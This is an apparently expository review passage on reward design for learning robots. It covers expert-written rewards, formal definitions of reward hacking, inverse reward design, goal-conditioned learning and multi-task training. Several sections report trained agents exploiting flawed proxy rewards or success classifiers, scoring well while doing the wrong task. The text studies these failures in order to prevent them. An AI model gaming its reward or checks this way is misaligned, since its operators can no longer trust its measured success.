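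Booth and colleagues report that 15 of the 22 experts (68%) who tried several rewards and submitted one that worked in the easy layouts had overfitted it. They counted a reward as overfitted if an earlier one by the same person did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms. The margin was 20,000 well-fed steps over 5,000 attempts, or four steps in each 200-step attempt. This test is rather strict because it ignored which algorithm the person had chosen, but some of the losses were very large. One participant abandoned a reward that scored 138,092 with one of the algorithms for another that scored 1,031.

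Experts wrote invalid rewards mainly because they scored single moments, whereas the algorithm maximises total reward over time. In the study, 83% of participants ranked the four conditions by how good each one seemed and assigned numbers to match. Only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate. One participant gave −1 for being hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and 1 for neither. Each number looks reasonable, but the best policy under this reward is to stay at the water and keep drinking.

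A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose food and water are nine steps apart, thirst returns exactly ten steps after a drink, and rewards are not discounted. On a trip to the food, the agent walks nine steps while hungry but not thirsty (a reward of 2.7), eats once (1), and walks back nine steps while hungry and thirsty (−9). The trip earns −5.3 over 19 steps, while staying at the water for the same 19 steps earns 5.7. Yet the trip is better by the true score, which gives it 1 and staying 0.

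People can recognise this mistake and still make it. Another participant said aloud that a positive reward for being only hungry was wrong, because the agent would collect it at the water and not look for food. That participant's submitted reward still gave 0.5 for being only hungry, and it failed when food and water were in opposite corners.

### From the gridworld to a robot

The percentages from this study do not transfer to robotics. The participants, mostly students, had one hour to work on a single toy problem. Roboticists usually start from a published reward, and many teams keep the same algorithm and a discount near 0.99, so it matters less to them that a reward might fail with other settings. Walking also suits moment-by-moment scoring better than finding food does. A robot that tracks its commanded speed at every moment has walked well, whereas the agent in Hungry Thirsty has to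 go through bad moments to reach better ones.

The same diagnosis applies to robots, because every return is a sum of rewards. Popov's arm held on to its brick for much the same reason that the agent stayed at the water. The risk is greatest for tasks with several stages, such as walking to a site and then crouching under a pipe. A robot's reward also has far more than four numbers, and its designer has no exact true score to check them against. *Mind the Phase* (2026) notes another way that physical robots depend on the training set-up: a policy can exploit rapid control signals that the hardware cannot reproduce, which is one reason designers include smoothness penalties.

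### When can a written reward be exploited?

The written reward is a *proxy* for the true reward, which is what people actually want. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call the two rewards *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_true(π) < J_true(π′) and J_proxy(π) > J_proxy(π′)

Here J is the expected return. Switching from π′ to π increases the proxy return but reduces the true return. If no such pair of policies exists, the rewards are *unhackable*.

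In one example, a robot can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. If a proxy reward gives 1 for the attic and nothing for the other rooms, it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two, although the owner would value the two rooms more. If it gives 1 each for the attic and the bedroom but nothing for the kitchen, it never ranks a worse set of rooms above a better one. Whether a proxy is safe also depends on the true values. A proxy that gives 1 for every room is safe if the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

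These cases are no longer safe once the robot can act at random. For example, a proxy might omit only the kitchen when every room is truly worth 1. A policy that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else then has a true return of 1 but a proxy return of 0. A policy that cleans the attic half the time and otherwise does nothing has a return of 0.5 under both. The proxy therefore ranks the second policy higher, although the first is better.

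The main theorem generalises this. Over the set of all policies, including random ones, two rewards are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or if one of them gives every policy the same return. A return is a weighted sum of how often the policy takes each action in each state, so if the weights for two rewards point in different directions, some small change in behaviour raises one return and lowers the other. The result still holds for only the policies that are close to the best by the proxy, so better training does not remove the problem. But for a finite list of policies, a useful unhackable proxy that differs from the true reward always exists, although the expert may not have found it.

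The theorem covers worlds with finitely many states and actions, so it doesn't directly apply to a walking robot. Skalse and colleagues also say that their definition is arguably too strict, because it counts a pair of rewards as hackable even if training would never reach the policies that make it so. They cite experiments by Pan and colleagues, who deliberately built flawed proxies and saw them exploited in five of nine settings. A hackable reward therefore won't necessarily fail, but an expert can't rule out failure by showing that the reward is roughly right.

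*Correlated Proxies* (2024) defines reward hacking in a way that is closer to practice. The proxy must correlate with the true reward in the situations a base policy encounters, and hacking occurs when the policy that scores best on the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy. If the base policy is a robot's current controller, hacking means that further training made the robot worse. Learned rewards can also be exploited. In *CriticHack* (2026), training a robot on a reward computed from images increased both its successes and its failures with the wrong object.

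### Does iteration repair the errors?

Engineers can reply that these failures were mostly fixed in the end. Popov's arm learned to stack, and Bora's humanoid learned to stand still. In *Isaac Sim-to-Real* (2026), early versions of a quadruped controller pushed joints to their limits and scraped the lower legs along the ground when the robot walked backwards, so the designers added a penalty for each fault. Skalse and colleagues themselves wrote in 2022 that reward hacking had usually been avoidable in practice, with some care. With fast simulation, each repair takes little computing time, and tools can help experts choose better rewards. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) tested a score that measures how well a reward agrees with people's preferences between examples of behaviour. In a study with 11 practitioners, again in Hungry Thirsty, the score raised the rate at which they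 picked successful rewards by 41%.

This reply is right about faults that somebody sees, such as a leg that visibly scrapes the ground on video. Measuring the real task separately from the reward, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends, catches other faults. But those measures can be wrong too. Bora's training schedule made a leg-lifting exercise harder whenever the average error across ten joints was small enough. The robot passed every check, although the hip that should have lifted the leg missed its target by 59 degrees. A separate test pushed every simulated robot at the same point in its stride. A push of 0.5 metres per second from one side seemed to topple 88% of robots, and one of 2.0 metres per second only 50%. When the pushes came at random times and the results were averaged over four directions, 3% and 47% of walking robots fell.

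Automatic detection does not yet solve this problem. The detectors in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) found 81.7% of the cases that human experts had labelled as reward hacking. The tests used games and simulated control tasks, and the detector for gamed rewards needs a measure of the true objective, which reward designers usually lack.

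Better simulation mainly helps with rewards that work only in a particular simulator. A perfect model of water would not stop the robot from spilling it if the reward ignored spills. It would let an expert see the robot spill water on electronics, but only if someone had put electronics on the simulated table.

Rare harms are even harder to catch in testing. If a robot does damage in 1% of runs, there is about a 5% chance that 300 test runs will show none. Testing ten behaviours and the 90 switches between them with 300 runs each takes 30,000 runs, which is easy in simulation but slow on hardware. Dharna and colleagues conclude that a new objective should stay "untrusted even after extensive experimentation". That seems too pessimistic for visible faults in a single gait, since engineers do get robots to walk. But it is sensible for harms that are rare or that no test scene includes, and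 those harms matter most for safety.

### Treating the written reward as evidence

Another response is to change how the robot uses the reward. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats the written reward as evidence about what the designer wants, not as a definition of it. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that work well in the situations they have in mind, an assumption that Ratner and colleagues later used to merge rewards.

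In their test world, Lavaland, a robot crosses a grid to reach a target. The designer has seen only maps of dirt and grass and writes a reward for those. The robot then meets maps in which 5% of the squares are lava. The program scores each candidate for the true reward by

probability of w ∝ prior(w) × exp(β w·φ) / Z(w)

The vector w holds the candidate's weights for each kind of terrain, and φ counts how much of each terrain the robot crosses when it follows the written reward on the training maps. As before, β is the designer's skill, and Z(w) corrects for how well other written rewards would have scored under the same candidate. The training maps contain no lava, so the lava entry in φ is zero, and the lava weight affects the probability only through the prior. The written reward therefore leaves the program as uncertain about lava as it was at the start.

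The robot then chooses the route that does best under the worst plausible reward. Suppose reaching the target adds 10 and each step subtracts 1. A four-step route crosses one lava square, and an eight-step route avoids it. If lava might be worth −20, 0 or 20, the short route scores −14 in the worst case and the long one scores 2, so the robot takes the long route. If it planned with the average reward instead, as Ratner and colleagues do, the short route would score 6 and the robot would cross the lava.

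In the simple version of Lavaland, the robot reliably avoided the lava, while a robot that directly optimized the written reward often crossed it. The method also helped when the robot had only raw sensor readings and no label for lava. It did much worse when a classifier first sorted each square into known terrain types, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

This caution would also make a robot avoid good things its designer didn't consider, such as a pot of gold, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out. They suggest that the robot ask the designer instead. Their method also assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and it has to solve a planning problem for many candidate rewards. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) relaxes the assumption about features and requires only that a program can perform Bayesian inference over the possible true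 rewards. The computation needed for planning remains an obstacle for legged robots, as it does with He and Dragan's method.

Inverse reward design also depends on the written reward working in training. In the study by Booth and colleagues, five of the 30 experts wrote rewards that failed even in the easiest layouts. The errors also followed a pattern, which the simple model of an imperfect designer does not account for. Bora's twisted waist appeared during training, so the method would treat it as evidence that the designer wanted the robot to walk that way.

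## Can goal states replace rewards?

Specifying a goal state takes an expert much less work than writing a reward. Instead of writing ten weighted formulas, the expert describes where the robot or an object should end up, and training finds a way to get there. According to *Hindsight Expectation Maximization for Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2020), yes-or-no rewards for reaching a goal are "trivial to specify". That is nearly true when a box has to reach a spot on a table, but less true when a robot has to crouch to clear a pipe.

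### One policy, many targets

Goal-conditioned learning trains a single policy π(a | s, g), where g is the goal. The training program picks a goal for each practice attempt, and at every step the robot receives

r = 0 if the distance to g is at most ε, and −1 otherwise

The number ε is the *tolerance*. Each step outside it carries a penalty of 1, so the best policy gets within tolerance as soon as possible and stays there. The same formula works for every goal because the target is an input.

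Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Hindsight Experience Replay*, trained a simulated robot arm this way on three tasks: pushing a box, sliding a puck to a place beyond the arm's reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Each goal was a target position for the object, with a tolerance of 7 centimetres for the box and 20 for the puck. Within each task, one policy handled any target in range. That saves a lot of work, but pushing one box to a thousand different targets is still only one recognisable behaviour.

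### Learning from misses

This reward is sparse, so a robot that never reaches its goal has nothing to learn from. *Hindsight relabelling* addresses this by replacing the original goal, after the attempt, with the place the robot did reach. For example, if a hand has to reach a point 40 centimetres away with a tolerance of 2 centimetres, and it stops at 25, the attempt earns no reward for the original goal but counts as a success at reaching the 25-centimetre point.

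| Step | Hand position | Reward if the goal is 40 cm | Reward if the goal is 25 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 2 | 18 cm | −1 | −1 |
| 3 | 25 cm | −1 | 0 |

The program stores the attempt twice, once with each goal. The second copy is a valid example of how to reach 25 centimetres, because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the arm responds to them. The learning algorithm must be *off-policy*, meaning it can learn from actions chosen for another purpose. As the robot's attempts cover a wider area, the network learns to reach more places, eventually including the original target.

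Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a row of switches that the learner had to set to a random pattern, flipping one per step. Ordinary training failed with more than 13 switches, while training with relabelling worked with 50. On the arm, the same algorithm solved none of the three tasks without relabelling and nearly mastered all three with it. Relabelling worked best when the program replayed each step with four or eight substitute goals, taken from positions the object reached later in the same attempt. The arm also learned faster by practising many goals than by practising only the one that mattered.

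They then ran the lifting policy on a physical robot, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it with 1 centimetre of random error in the positions it received, it succeeded in all five.

Rewards based on distance did worse. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several simple formulas that rewarded the arm for bringing the object closer to its goal, but the arm solved no task with any of them, with or without relabelling. In some runs the arm learned not to touch the box, because a clumsy push in the wrong direction reduced its reward. More elaborate formulas can work, as they did for Popov's brick-stacking arm, but designing them takes much more knowledge of the task.

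The goal reward also needed a person to arrange the practice so that the arm would sometimes succeed. For lifting, half of the practice attempts began from a state the researchers had recorded, with the box already in the gripper. They later found that they could start every attempt without the box in the gripper if they put some of the goals on the table.

### What the expert still chooses

Someone has to decide which variables define a goal state. Andrychowicz and colleagues used only the object's position, so a box that arrives upside down counts as a success. For turning an object in a robot hand, *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026) sets tolerances for position, angle and speed, and the object may have to stay within them for up to 20 control steps, or 60 for a lightbulb. Without the speed and time requirements, an object that passed through the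 right pose while falling would count as a success.

When a goal has several variables, the expert also has to decide how much each one counts relative to the others. To choose practice goals, the same method multiplies differences in position by 50 and differences in rotation by 2, then adds them. Reward designers tune the same kind of weights. If the units are metres and radians, a shift of 1 centimetre counts as much as a turn of 14 degrees.

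The choice of practice goals can determine whether a robot learns a task. In *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), a simulated hand that practised the full range of goals from the start reached 6.2% of its targets. It reached 59.5% when training began with small changes of pose and the range widened as the hand improved.

An expert can even hide a shaped reward inside a goal. In *Self-Supervised On-Policy Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Proximal Policy Optimisation*, Osman, Abramowitz and colleagues (2026) include a grid task in which an agent must fetch a key, open a door and walk to a square. They encode the goal as one progress number between 0 and 1, which combines the key's distance from the door with the agent's distance from the square. Their method uses no reward function, but whoever designed that number had to know the stages of the task.

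### Too loose or too tight

To illustrate the effect of the tolerance, suppose a robot must lower its body to 21 centimetres or less to pass under a pipe. The goal is a body height of 20 centimetres, but even in a good crouch the body sways around that height with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres.

| Tolerance | Heights that count as success | Share of time a good crouch counts | Does every accepted height clear the pipe? |
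|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 cm | 19.9 to 20.1 cm | 16% | Yes |
| 1 cm | 19 to 21 cm | 95% | Yes |
| 5 cm | 15 to 25 cm | nearly 100% | No |

With the loosest tolerance, a robot that starts from a standing position earns the most reward by stopping at about 25 centimetres, because it gets there soonest and going lower earns nothing more. It then hits the pipe but still gets a perfect score. With the tightest tolerance, a good crouch gets −1 most of the time, so its reward is hardly different from that of a bad one.

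A tight tolerance also makes early successes rare. If a box ends up at random in the 30-centimetre square that Andrychowicz and colleagues used, it lands within 7 centimetres of a central target 17% of the time, but within 1 centimetre only 0.35% of the time. Their box was 5 centimetres wide, though, so with a tolerance of 7 centimetres it could miss its target by more than its own width and still count as a success.

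Designers therefore often start with a loose tolerance and tighten it later. *DexPBT* (2023), a method for robot hands, starts at 7.5 centimetres and cuts the tolerance by a tenth whenever the policy does well enough, reaching the required 1 centimetre after 20 cuts. The review *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes another system that narrows a fingertip threshold from 6 centimetres to 4.

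Fournier, Chetouani and colleagues (2018), in *Accuracy-based Curriculum Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested how varying the required accuracy affects learning on a simulated two-joint arm. One group of arms always trained at a tolerance of 0.02, and another at random tolerances between 0.02 and 0.05. When tested at 0.02, the second group had learned more efficiently, although only about a quarter of its practice was at that tolerance. A third group, trained by a program that favoured whichever tolerance showed the fastest change in success, did better still. The program moved from loose to tight tolerances without a preset schedule. Fournier and colleagues suggest that what an arm learns at one tolerance carries over to others because any reach that meets a tight tolerance also meets a looser one.

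Loosening the tolerance for reaching a goal doesn't always help. In *On the Benefit of Optimal Transport for Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2023), a simulated point had to reach goals in a square 18 units wide. With hindsight relabelling, training at the final tolerance of 0.05 worked better than training at random tolerances of up to 18. The loose tolerances probably added little, because a tolerance near 18 makes success almost automatic and relabelling already supplies successes at any tolerance.

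The tolerance also affects reported results. The in-hand policy reached 59.5% of its targets to within 10 degrees and 10 millimetres, and 77.0% when the tolerance was doubled.

### What an end state leaves out

A goal doesn't specify the route, as with Quartey's book-carrying robot. A planner that looks for the shortest route to a goal never takes a detour, even if its owner wants one. In *Goals vs. Rewards*, Rani, Booth and Sreedharan (2025) use this fact to prove that some routes are optimal under some reward but not under any goal. Their proof uses a reward of zero everywhere, which makes all routes equally good. It therefore doesn't show that a person could easily write a reward that makes the detour better than the other routes.

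A goal also doesn't specify how the robot should reach it. The 0 and −1 reward favours speed, so a robot may slam a cup down to end the attempt sooner. In one task that Osman and colleagues use, a simulated four-legged robot succeeds when its torso comes within 0.5 units of a target. The usual reward for this task includes a bonus for a healthy pose and a penalty for effort, but the goal includes neither.

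Side effects are the most serious omission for safety. The robot in Bharadhwaj's example that spills water on electronics still puts the cup in the right place. An expert can add "the electronics are dry" to the goal, but only after thinking of it, and rewards have the same problem. A safety condition can also easily be lost when the goal is encoded, as in a navigation task in the study by Osman and colleagues. They describe the goal as arriving without hitting walls or other robots, but encode it as a distance of zero from the target. Collisions then matter only if they stop the robot from arriving, whereas the standard reward for the task penalises both collisions and near misses.

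Finally, a goal state can't specify a gait. If the goal is a snapshot of a trot, the robot can satisfy it by standing in that pose or by passing through it while falling. Adding speed to the goal variables helps, but a goal of moving at 1 metre per second is just a speed command and doesn't specify the order in which the legs move. A designer can instead supply a new pose for every moment, as in motion tracking, or use goals as prompts for a controller pretrained on recorded movement.

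### Goal images and learned success detectors

A photograph of the finished task lets a person set a goal without naming any variables, but it specifies too much. It shows the arm, the shadows and everything else on the table, without indicating which of these the person cares about.

Suppose a 64 by 64 pixel goal image shows a puck that covers 40 pixels and a robot arm that covers 600 (both figures are invented). If the robot puts the puck in the right place but leaves its arm elsewhere, as many as 1,200 pixels can differ from the goal image. If it copies the arm's pose and ignores the puck, at most 80 pixels differ, so a reward for matching pixels would teach it to ignore the puck.

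Engineers can reduce this problem by compressing each image into a short code and comparing codes. The code typically keeps what is needed to redraw the image, which may not be what matters for the task. Engineers also still have to choose a threshold for how close two codes must be to count as a match. *Wish you were here* (2021) calculated this threshold from demonstrations, using the typical distance between the codes of nearby moments. If those moments were too close together, the reward missed real successes. Choosing moments too far apart made it accept false successes, which slowed learning and could leave a worse policy.

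Another option is to train a classifier on examples of success and failure and use its output as the reward. The policy then learns to produce whatever the classifier labels a success, including scenes unlike any of the training examples. If all the examples come from one camera, for instance, the classifier may label a gripper held between the camera and the object as a grasp. People can label such cases as failures and retrain the classifier, but they have to notice them first, and each new behaviour needs its own examples.

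### Do people find goals easier to write?

Rani and colleagues tested this with 30 participants recruited online, 21 of whom had never taken an AI course. Half watched videos of a robot and wrote a goal and a reward that would produce the same behaviour. The other half saw a goal or a reward and chose which of three videos matched it. The tasks were moving a suitcase, stacking blocks and driving a passenger in a battery-powered car. Each task involved six or seven yes-or-no facts, such as "the robot is holding the suitcase". For a goal, participants ticked the facts that should be true at the end. For a reward, they gave points to combinations of facts and actions.

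The researchers expected goals to be easier to get right than rewards. When the results showed the opposite, they ran two follow-up studies with new participants, five in the first and 15 in the second.

| Version | Answers per method | Correct goals | Correct rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main study | 45 | 18% | 47% |
| Videos also marked facts that became false | 15 | 73% | 67% |
| Points for facts only, one task | 15 | 67% | 67% |

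Most mistakes in the goals came from participants listing facts that were true only partway through the task. For example, they ticked "the robot is holding the suitcase", although the robot had put it down by the end. They were describing a procedure, which is easier to express as a reward because a reward can give points for intermediate steps. Once the videos marked which facts had stopped being true, the two methods performed about equally well. Participants also predicted behaviour about equally well from goals (93%) and from rewards (91%).

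Rani and colleagues call a specification *underspecified* if it allows unintended behaviours as well as the intended one, and *overspecified* if it is correct but contains more than it needs. People overspecified more often than they underspecified, though the researchers had expected them to leave things out. In the main study, 36% of rewards and 13% of goals were correct but overspecified, while 9% of rewards were correct but underspecified. In the follow-ups, every correct answer was overspecified. Extra conditions can rule out a better solution, but missing ones are more dangerous because they leave the robot free to do something nobody intended.

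Participants nevertheless preferred goals. In the main study, 87% of those who wrote specifications found goals easier. Writing a goal took 82 seconds on average, compared with 149 for a reward. Participants rated the mental demand at 9.4 out of 20 for goals and 12.7 for rewards.

The study had too few participants to rule out a moderate difference in accuracy. It also left out most of what makes either method hard to use on a robot. Nothing in the tasks was random, no one had to choose a tolerance or a distance measure, and a program worked out the best behaviour for each reward exactly. The rewards also didn't have to work with a particular learning algorithm, a requirement that many of the experts' rewards in the study by Booth and colleagues had failed to meet. Still, the result counts against the idea that ordinary people can write goals but not rewards.

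### Robots that set their own goals

If the robot chooses its own practice goals, the expert doesn't have to list them. The simplest way is to pick goals from places the robot has already been, but then it mostly practises what it already does. Pong, Dalal and colleagues (2019), in *Skew-Fit*, correct for this by giving each past state a weight of

p(state)^α, with α between −1 and 0

where p is an estimate of how common the state is. Suppose a door is closed in 95% of a robot's experience and open in 5%. With α = 0, 5% of practice goals show an open door. With α = −0.5 the share rises to 19%, and with α = −1 it is 50%. Practising those goals produces more experience of open doors, and the program then estimates p again. Pong and colleagues prove that under certain conditions this process ends with every reachable state equally likely to be a goal.

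Researchers tested the method on a real robot arm in front of a door, with camera images as goals and no reward for opening it. The arm occasionally opened the door after three hours, and after five and a half it succeeded 95% of the time. Without the weighting, it only began to open the door after five hours. People judged the results by eye because the door's angle was hard to measure.

Mistakes are fairly harmless when a robot arm practises with a door. A legged robot, however, can end up lying on its side at the bottom of a staircase, and a method that seeks out rare states would set such falls as goals to practise. An expert would have to define which states are off limits. Pong and colleagues also acknowledge that some tasks can't be expressed as a goal state, so self-generated goals don't help with gaits.

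### Learning distance from experience

Two points on either side of a wall are close together on a map but far apart for a robot. *Contrastive reinforcement learning* replaces the expert's distance measure with one that the robot learns from its own attempts. (Methods for discovering skills use a related idea, the number of steps between two states.) One network encodes the current state and action, and another encodes a possible goal. Training raises their similarity score when the goal is a state that the robot reached later in the same attempt, and lowers it when the goal comes from elsewhere. With ideal training, and apart from a term that doesn't depend on the action, the score becomes

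score = log (chance of reaching the goal after this action / how often the robot reaches that goal in general)

For example, if the robot usually reaches a goal 2% of the time and an action raises the chance to 20%, that action scores log 10, or 2.3. An action that raises it to only 5% scores 0.9, so the policy learns to prefer the first. *PRTS* (2026) points out that the underlying reward is a probability of reaching the goal, not a pass or fail at a fixed threshold. Training therefore doesn't need a tolerance, although people still need one to judge success.

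Osman and colleagues compared their version with ordinary training on hand-written rewards. Their version did as well or better on 12 of 18 tasks, but most of those were grid worlds and games with a few discrete actions. Hand-written rewards did better on the continuous control tasks, which are closest to robotics. Osman and colleagues also trained with seven reward designs and seven goal designs across two of the discrete tasks. Performance varied far more between rewards than between goals, even though some of the goals were very coarse. The algorithms may explain part of that difference, since several of the rewards were sparse and ordinary training works poorly with sparse rewards.

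Newer versions need even less from the user. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), the agent always attempts one hard goal, the finished task, so nobody has to supply easier goals for practice.

Park, Son and colleagues (2026) train an agent to stack up to eight cubes without rewards, demonstrations or earlier data in *Hyperspherical Contrastive Representations Unlock Planning and Exploration*. Strong exploration methods never completed the eight-cube tower in a billion steps, which would take a physical robot 231 days at 50 steps a second.

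Park and colleagues' agent breaks a distant goal into intermediate ones. It represents each state as a point on a sphere and places waypoints along the arc from the current state to the goal. In the simplest case, two waypoints between a state and a goal 90 degrees apart lie at 30 and 60 degrees. A learned rotation adjusts the arc because some changes are easier in one direction; for example, a tower falls faster than it goes up. The rotation also indicates how many waypoints a task needs, and performance dropped substantially when the researchers fixed that number. The agent can probably follow the resulting route, but the calculation doesn't check whether the route is safe.

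### Adding a safety limit to a goal

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision* (Quessy, Richardson and East, 2025) keeps the safety limit separate from the goal. The reward is the usual 0 within ε of a target state and −1 elsewhere, and the constraint caps the probability of a future violation at a level the expert sets.

Before exploring, the agent learns from some demonstrations that reach the goal and others that break the limit. It uses these to estimate a *safe set*, the region from which it can complete the task safely, and plans its movements to stay inside. In three simulated navigation tasks, an agent with too few demonstrations often missed the goal, classified more and more of the map as unsafe, and ended up staying at the start. With fewer than 125 demonstrations, it received no reward on the simplest task, steering a point around a block.

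Quessy and colleagues fixed this with a method they call optimistic forgetting. If recent attempts have gone badly, the program deletes the last 25 from its memory, which keeps the safe set from shrinking. The simplest task then needed only 25 demonstrations, and a harder one that had failed however many demonstrations it was given worked with 125. They report that the agent's estimate of where the limit is also became more accurate, even though deleting failed attempts could remove evidence of danger.

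Another experiment replaced the hand-designed demonstrations with unsupervised skill discovery. An agent learned four distinguishable behaviours this way, and the program sorted its attempts into those that reached the goal and those that hit the block. An agent trained on this more varied data took longer to learn the task than one trained on hand-designed demonstrations, but had a larger safe set after 50 rounds of practice. The agent that produced the data also had trouble stopping at the goal, which probably slowed learning.

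This still took a fair amount of expert input. The researchers steered discovery with the distance to the goal, then added a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for hitting the block, because otherwise the agent got stuck there. The agent also practised for 4 million steps without a safe set and hit the block on purpose to collect examples. These collisions are harmless for a simulated point, but a walking robot would have to collect its examples of falls in simulation or break hardware. Quessy and colleagues expect more complex tasks to need more behaviours, but training took too long to be useful when they tried 16 and 64 instead of four.

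## What happens to supervision as behaviours are added?

A second behaviour needs its own reward and has to share a network with the first. Both problems arose with Massagué Respall's one-legged hopper. The upward reward included a factor of two to match the forward reward, so anyone who later doubled the forward reward would have to double that factor too. The penalty for moving forward during upward jumps had to be large enough to keep the two behaviours distinct, but small enough that a hopper could drift a little without losing most of its reward.

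Even with balanced rewards, training settled on one behaviour. Massagué Respall considers the probable cause to be how the training program compares variants of the network, but did not test this directly. The program tests variants in pairs, adding a random change to the network's weights in one and subtracting it in the other, then moves the network towards whichever scored higher. The two variants can be given different jumps to perform. Suppose forward jumps currently earn about 100 and upward jumps about 20, and a change makes the hopper slightly worse at both. The variant with the change added has to jump forward and scores 95. The variant with the change subtracted is slightly better at both jumps, but it has to jump up and scores 25, so the program adopts the harmful change.

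Giving both variants the same behaviour fixes the comparison, which is now 95 against 105. Testing each variant on both behaviours and adding the scores also helps, but a change that gains 10 points forward and loses 5 upward still gets a higher total. Massagué Respall then let half of the network's internal neurons turn the other half up or down, so that different neurons could specialise in different behaviours. This brought no significant improvement.

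A follow-up study, Massagué Respall and Nolfi's *Development of Multiple Behaviors in Evolving Robots* (2020), removed differences in reward scale by training a simulated four-legged robot to walk 45 degrees to the left or to the right. The two rewards are mirror images, so nobody had to balance them. But when the program added each variant's two scores, only 1 of 16 training runs produced a robot that walked well in both directions. In the other 15, the robot walked well in one direction and scored about zero in the other.

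They then ranked the variants separately for each behaviour, worked out from each ranking how the network should change, and added the two changes together. With the same amount of practice, 10 of 16 runs produced a robot that walked well both ways. Under ranking, the best variant at either behaviour gets the same credit, however many points it wins by. However, the ten successful robots averaged only 576 points over the two directions, while the 15 one-way walkers averaged about 750 in their good direction. Massagué Respall and Nolfi tested only two behaviours and left larger numbers to future work.

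### Conflicting gradients

A behaviour's *gradient* is the direction in which a small change to the network's weights raises that behaviour's return fastest. Two gradients conflict if they point more than 90 degrees apart, because a small step along one then lowers the other behaviour's return.

In a network with only two weights, the gradient might be (4, 1) for walking and (−1, 1) for crouching. Increasing the second weight improves both behaviours, but increasing the first improves walking and worsens crouching. We can find how much a small step changes a behaviour's return by multiplying the step by that behaviour's gradient, entry by entry, and adding the results.

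| How the program combines the gradients | Step | Effect on walking | Effect on crouching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adds them | (3, 2) | +14 | −1 |
| Scales both to length 1, then adds them | (0.26, 0.95) | +2.0 | +0.7 |
| Removes the conflicting part of each, then adds them | (2.2, 3.7) | +12.5 | +1.5 |

Simply adding the gradients harms crouching because the walking gradient is almost three times as long as the crouching gradient. Its length depends partly on the scale of the walking reward, so an expert who doubles every weight in that reward also doubles the walking gradient's influence on crouching, without changing the crouching reward.

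PCGrad, the method in the last row, works well in practice but doesn't guarantee that training will converge, according to *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025). That paper adapts PCGrad to robots by giving the objectives priorities and separating the task from regularisers such as smoothness. An expert still has to sort the terms, but sorting them probably takes less work than choosing a weight for each one.

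### Separate value estimates

Most training methods in robotics use a second network, the *critic*, to predict the return from each situation. An action's *advantage* is how much the actual return exceeds the critic's prediction, and training makes actions with a high advantage more likely.

When several behaviours share a critic, most training problems arise in the critic. *Benchmarking Massively Parallelized Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Robotics Tasks* (Joshi, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared training methods on 50 manipulation tasks and 20 obstacle courses, and found that gradient conflicts affect the critic more than the policy. *Scaling Tasks, Not Samples* (2026) describes shared critics as especially prone to instability when tasks have different reward scales. If a critic must predict returns in the hundreds for one behaviour and in the tens for another, it makes its largest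 errors on the first, so training concentrates on reducing those errors.

In *Perceptive Humanoid Motion from Simulation* (Hu, Abuduweili and colleagues, 2026), a single policy had to make a Unitree G1 humanoid walk to objects, sit on chairs, side-step through half-open doors, crouch, crawl and push a box. For every skill, six reward terms, each worth up to 1 per step, measure how closely the robot follows a planned motion. Pushing has two more terms, for the box's position and orientation, because otherwise the robot could earn full reward by making the pushing motion in empty air. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no penalties, the highest possible return is 600 for walking and 800 for pushing.

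Hu and colleagues kept the shared policy but trained three critics: one for walking and getting past obstacles, one for pushing and one for sitting. Each critic learns only from attempts at its own family of skills. The program then puts the advantages on a common scale:

standardised advantage = (advantage − family average) / family standard deviation

Suppose advantages average zero in both families, with a standard deviation of 2 in walking and 20 in pushing. If the program standardises equal numbers of walking and pushing advantages together, an action one standard deviation above its family's average gets a standardised advantage of 0.14 in walking and 1.41 in pushing. If it standardises each family separately, both actions get 1.

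The robot completed 91% of 360 trials in six real environments that it had never seen. Hu and colleagues didn't run the same system with one shared critic, so it is unclear how much the separate critics contributed. Using separate critics also adds some work as skills are added, because someone has to decide which skills belong together, and each family needs its own critic and round of initial training.

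Using the same reward for every behaviour does not remove the conflict. *QTOP* (Peschl, Kianfar and Dijkman, 2026) trained a G1 to copy many recorded movements with one reward for closeness to the recording. The gradients for different movements still conflicted, more so in the critic than in the policy. Some movements are harder than others, so their returns differ even when the reward formula is the same.

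Their remedy needs no families. The critic predicts a range of possible returns, with a probability for each, and the advantage depends partly on where the actual return falls in that range:

advantage = 2 × (predicted probability of a lower return − 0.5)

A return that exceeds 75% of the predicted range gets an advantage of 0.5, whether returns for that movement are in the tens or the hundreds. On 32 movements, this made the size of advantages vary 68% less between movements. The full method, which also uses a different optimiser, reduced tracking errors by about 10% compared with standard training. An algorithm can therefore do much of the balancing between behaviours, but somebody still has to specify each one.

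### Combining objectives without fixed weights

Designers usually set the weight of each objective before the robot moves. In *Resolving Conflicts Where and When They Arise*, Mengers and Brock (2026) have the robot set priorities as it moves, without a trained policy. The designer writes a cost function for each objective, and the robot repeatedly calculates which movement would reduce each cost fastest. The objective with the steepest gradient takes priority, and the others can influence only the directions of movement that don't interfere with it. If two objectives call for opposite movements, for example when a wall stands between the robot and its target, the robot moves sideways until they no longer conflict.

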